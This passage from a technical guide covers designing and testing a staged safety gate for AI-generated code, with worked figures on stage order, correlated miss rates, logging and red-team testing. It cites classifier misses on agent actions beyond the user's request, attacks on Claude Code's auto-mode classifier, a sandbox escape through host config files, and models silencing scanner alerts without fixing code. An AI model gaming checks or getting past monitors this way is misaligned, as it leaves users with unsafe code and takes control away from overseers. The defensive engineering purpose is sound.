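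To test whether configuration files are protected, the operator can have a program in the sandbox try to create an empty copy of each file that the host's tools read at startup. Every attempt should fail, even if the file doesn't exist yet. In normal use, signs of trouble include a new settings file after a run and a host program starting a command from the agent's folder.

The sales task avoids this gap because its only output is a number, which the supervisor checks before passing it on. A coding agent can't avoid it completely, because its output is code that somebody wants to run. Its operator can run the tests and the build in a sandbox too, but the sandbox no longer limits the harm the finished software can do once that software runs with wider permissions.

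## Ordering the stages and testing the whole pipeline

The order depends partly on what each stage requires. An allowlist check needs the expanded syntax tree, a proof checker needs a specification, and a trial run needs a sandbox. Within these limits, the operator can save time by putting fast stages that reject many programs ahead of slow stages.

### Cheap refusals first

Pigment's prototype ran these stages in the wrong order, starting a container before checking the code. It used a library called llm-sandbox, whose text patterns could reject import statements, but only after the library had started a container. Pigment added the two imports it allowed, pandas and numpy, after the check. Blondel and colleagues report that the model kept writing its own imports however they worded the prompt, so the system kept creating containers for programs that the check then rejected. Each start could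 be slow, since a new machine took at least 30 seconds to become available and a machine without the container's image took 8 to 12 seconds to download it. A simple search for imports before the container started prevented these unnecessary starts.

They also warn that this check is not the security boundary, because pandas gives access to `os`, just as `random` does.

Some invented figures show how much the order can matter. Suppose a tree check takes 0.01 seconds and refuses 40 per cent of programs, while a trial run takes 2 seconds and refuses 10 per cent. The mean time per program is:

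- tree check first: 0.01 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.21 seconds;
- trial run first: 2 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 2.009 seconds.

In general, if stage A takes *c*ₐ seconds per program and refuses a fraction *r*ₐ of programs, and stage B takes *c*ᵦ seconds and refuses a fraction *r*ᵦ, then A should go first when *c*ₐ/*r*ₐ is smaller than *c*ᵦ/*r*ᵦ. This ratio is the average time spent per refusal, which is 0.025 seconds for the tree check and 20 seconds for the trial run.

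A fast stage that rarely refuses anything can therefore belong after a slower one. A scanner that takes 0.5 seconds and refuses 1 per cent of programs uses 50 seconds per refusal, so running the trial first would save 0.03 seconds per program. But it would also let a few more hostile programs attack the sandbox, and I expect few operators would find the time saved worth that risk.

The measured differences in running time are much larger. In Pourleyli and colleagues' study, static scanning took about 0.06 seconds per file. The language model's review, repeated five times, took about 58 seconds per file, and each attempt to confirm a flaw by exploiting it took another 33 seconds. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a conventional analyser from the security company Snyk with several AI reviewers on 20 web applications. Snyk's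 analyser finished in 8 minutes, while the main AI reviewers took 2.4 to 8.9 hours.

### Cheap approvals are riskier

Putting a cheap stage first adds no misses if it can only refuse programs, but it can add some if it can also approve programs, which then skip the slower stage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a design of the second kind. A model called a classifier decides whether each of the agent's actions may go ahead. It first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged.

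| | Quick filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Actions beyond the user's request missed | 6.6% | 17% |

As with CodeShield's two tiers, the second step removes false alarms but can't catch what the first missed. For an agent that takes 200 harmless actions, the second step cuts the expected number of wrongly blocked actions from 17 to about one. Fewer false alarms may justify the misses in a tool whose users would otherwise turn the checks off. In a gate for possibly hostile programs, any stage should be able to block a program, even though this causes more false alarms.

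### Why miss rates don't multiply

Suppose one stage misses 20 per cent of bad programs and another misses 30 per cent. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent. If the second stage misses every program the first misses, the combined rate stays at 20 per cent.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general formula. For stages A and B with average miss rates *Q*ₐ and *Q*ᵦ:

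P(both miss) = *Q*ₐ*Q*ᵦ + covariance

The covariance is positive when the programs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Here is an invented example in which half the bad programs call a forbidden function openly and half disguise the call:

| | A misses | B misses | C misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open calls | 2% | 4% | 56% |
| Disguised calls | 38% | 56% | 4% |
| Average | 20% | 30% | 30% |

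If errors are independent within each row, A and B together miss 10.7 per cent, while A and C miss only 1.3 per cent. B and C have the same average, but C is strong where A is weak. An attacker also chooses which kind of program to send, and if every call is disguised, A and B miss 21.3 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini therefore recommend measuring each defence by category of attack instead of by one average.

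Real checkers miss some of the same vulnerabilities. Of the 108 vulnerabilities in the test by Tal and colleagues, Snyk's analyser missed 19 and Claude Code's security review, running Opus 5, missed 23. If their errors were independent, about four would have been missed by both, but seven were. Five other AI set-ups also missed all seven. The excess over four could be due to chance, but multiplying the two miss rates would still have been a poor basis for a safety claim.

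The same test suggests combining different kinds of checker. Snyk's analyser and the Claude review together found 101 vulnerabilities, while the best pair of AI reviewers found 89, no more than Snyk's analyser found alone. Snyk's employees ran the test and built its set of vulnerabilities. They also required each report to give nearly the exact line, which lowered the score of OpenAI's Codex Security because it often pointed a few lines too high. A gate that refuses whole programs could still have used many of those reports.

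Stages that share a model deserve particular suspicion. Pourleyli and colleagues used one model both to suggest flaws and to confirm them, and they acknowledge that the two steps may make the same errors. The model confirmed all 29 of its suggestions in two categories concerning predictable random numbers.

### When a stage can't finish

Each stage should return one of three results: passed, refused or not checked. The pipeline should treat "not checked" as a refusal, because otherwise an attacker could get through by writing a program that exhausts the checker.

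An output file with no alerts may come from an incomplete scan. By default, Semgrep gives each rule five seconds on a file and gives up on the file after three time-outs. If some CodeQL queries time out, others may still produce results, according to GitHub's *About exit codes*. CodeQL has separate exit codes for cancellation, lack of memory and internal errors, and a severe failure can produce yet another code. The gate should therefore accept only the success code instead of checking for a list of known failures.

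After a time-out, the pipeline can try once more with a longer limit. Semgrep gives 3 to 30 seconds as the typical range. If the retry also fails, the pipeline can ask the model for a shorter or simpler program. The operator should decide in advance what happens if a scanner is out of service, since someone under pressure may otherwise switch it off and forget to turn it back on.

### When to ask a person

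Asking a person about every uncertain program works badly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 143 of these commands, while the classifier blocked 937. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

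People were also a poor second check. They caught only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had none of their own files at stake, so a careful owner might do better. Still, the result is a good reason not to count human approval as a strong stage.

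A person is more useful when the question is what the user wants. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. An approval request should describe the code's effect, such as "delete 214 customer records", because the user may be unable to judge the code itself. Users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The gap suggests that people read some requests closely, though plans may simply need more changes.

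Repeated blocks are another reason to stop and ask a person. Claude Code does so after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the process if nobody is there to answer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Which tasks may skip stages

Low-risk tasks can skip some checks, provided that the pipeline, not the model, classifies them as low-risk. It should classify tasks by what the sandbox lets the program do. A program that can only read a copy of `sales.csv` and return one number to the file's owner may not need a slow review by a language model. It still needs the sandbox, because the sandbox's restrictions make the task low-risk.

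Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project without a classifier check, since users can review edits through version control. Edits to some project files still need a check, because a settings file inside the project may start a program outside the sandbox. Auto mode also suspends any rule that lets the agent run every Python command unchecked, because such a rule would let even the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

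OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* offers a starting point for setting risk levels. Level 1 applies to every AI system, Level 2 to systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 to systems that must withstand sophisticated attacks.

### Labels and logs

Users need to know which checks a program has passed. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, describe a research assistant that attaches one of three labels to the code it returns:

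| Label | Language | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | Python | Ran the code in a sandbox |
| Compiled | C++ | Compiled it, which includes checking types |
| Linted | R | Parsed it and searched for common mistakes |

Fischer and colleagues choose the check by programming language instead of letting the model choose, because the model has an incentive to pick the least demanding one. Without a label showing which check was used, a user might assume that R code had run successfully when nobody had run it.

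Even the label "executed" means only that the code ran without an error. A script can run and still plot the wrong column, so the assistant returns the figure with the code for the user to inspect. None of the labels shows that a program follows a security policy. A gate could add that information by listing each stage's result, for example "allowlist passed, scanner timed out".

The log needs more detail, so that the operator can reconstruct a decision later:

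- hashes of the program, its inputs and the policy;
- the versions of the model, the language and every checker;
- each stage's result, running time and the rule behind any refusal;
- the number of retries, and any decision by a person;
- every request that the sandbox blocked.

A request that the sandbox blocks is especially informative because it usually means the earlier stages missed something. The operator should also review a random sample of approved programs, since a violation that every stage misses leaves no refusal in the log.

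### Planting violations

Testing should start with a harmless violation for each stage, in a copy of the pipeline with no real data or passwords:

| Stage | Planted violation | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A default argument that prints a word | The word doesn't appear during checking |
| Allowlist | `f = eval`, with no call | Refusal |
| Scanner | Program D with ordinary region names | An alert on `os.system` |
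| Residual check | A cell containing `2**3` | An error before the cell runs |
| Sandbox | An attempt to create an empty file | The attempt fails and appears in the log |

The operator should run these tests on each stage alone as well as on the whole pipeline. Otherwise, an allowlist that refuses nearly everything could hide a broken scanner behind it.

The tests need ordinary programs just as much, because a pipeline that refused everything would pass every test above. These programs should come from real requests that nobody used when writing the rules. False alarms add up across stages, so if three stages each refuse a different 2 per cent of harmless programs, the pipeline refuses 6 per cent of them.

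Next, the operator repeats the tests with each stage switched off in turn. Suppose the full pipeline catches 196 of 200 planted violations, but only 170 without the allowlist and 196 without the scanner. The scanner adds nothing on this set, but it may still be worth keeping if the set contains few of the data flows it looks for. To test without the sandbox, the operator should count the programs that the static stages approve, without running any of them unprotected.

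If a model used a scanner's alerts to repair code, the pipeline must use a different check to evaluate the result, because Lunghi and colleagues found that models can silence alerts without making programs safer.

### Testing again after a change

A new model, language version or policy can invalidate earlier results. Fischer and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three specialised agents did worse after GPT-5 replaced the models they were built around. Fischer's team requires its own system to pass 18 fixed test cases before deploying any change to the software around the model.

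Changing a reviewer's instructions can also change how many vulnerabilities it finds. Claude Code's built-in security review instructs the model to ignore one class of vulnerability and to report two others only when it is extremely confident. Tal and colleagues report that Opus 5 found 9 of the 20 vulnerabilities in these three classes with those instructions, and 16 with a general audit prompt.

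An improved classifier can still miss attacks that the old one caught. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but let through about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught. An operator should therefore keep the old tests and add new ones.

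### How many trials a claim needs

A clean test result supports only a limited claim, such as the bound of 0.6 per cent from Shinde and colleagues' 470 blocks. The same calculation gives the number of trials that other claims need at 95 per cent confidence:

| Claimed miss rate | Trials needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small rates, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the rate. A single miss raises the requirement for the 1 per cent claim from 299 trials to 473. Anthropic's 17 per cent figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent.

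These counts assume independent trials. A thousand versions of one violation, with different variable names, may amount to little more than one trial.

None of these numbers applies to an attacker who adapts. Once attackers find a program that gets through, they can send it again, and the miss rate for that program is 100 per cent. A fixed test set can show that old weaknesses remain closed, but not how long someone would take to find a new one.

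The operator needs people or models to try to break the pipeline. These testers should have the pipeline's rules, its refusal messages and a stated budget of time and computation. Littlewood and Strigini suggest measuring security by the time to the first successful intrusion, which suits this kind of test better than a percentage. A result such as "Two people with the source code found no way through in ten days" is modest, but an operator can check and repeat it.

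### Acceptance checklist

An operator can use the following list to accept or reject a pipeline. OWASP's standard is much longer, with 191 testable requirements. It recommends citing its version number because the requirements' identifiers may change between versions.

- The policy states what programs may read, write, contact and consume.
- No generated code runs outside a sandbox, including during parsing and expansion.
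- The pipeline runs exactly the program that it checked.
- The allowlist refuses every form of runtime evaluation, unless a later control covers the new code.
- A time-out, crash or parsing failure leads to refusal.
- The sandbox enforces the whole policy without relying on earlier stages, apart from limits that a supervisor outside it enforces.
- Limits on messages, retries and use of private data apply to the whole task.
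- The pipeline, not the model, decides which checks a task may skip.
- Requests to a person are rare and describe effects.
- Each stage catches its planted violation when it runs alone.
- The operator has measured false alarms on ordinary programs that played no part in writing the rules.
- Every claimed miss rate comes with the number of trials, their source and the results by type of violation.
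- Someone with full knowledge of the rules has tried to get past the pipeline.
- Any change of model, prompt, language version, checker or policy triggers all the tests again.
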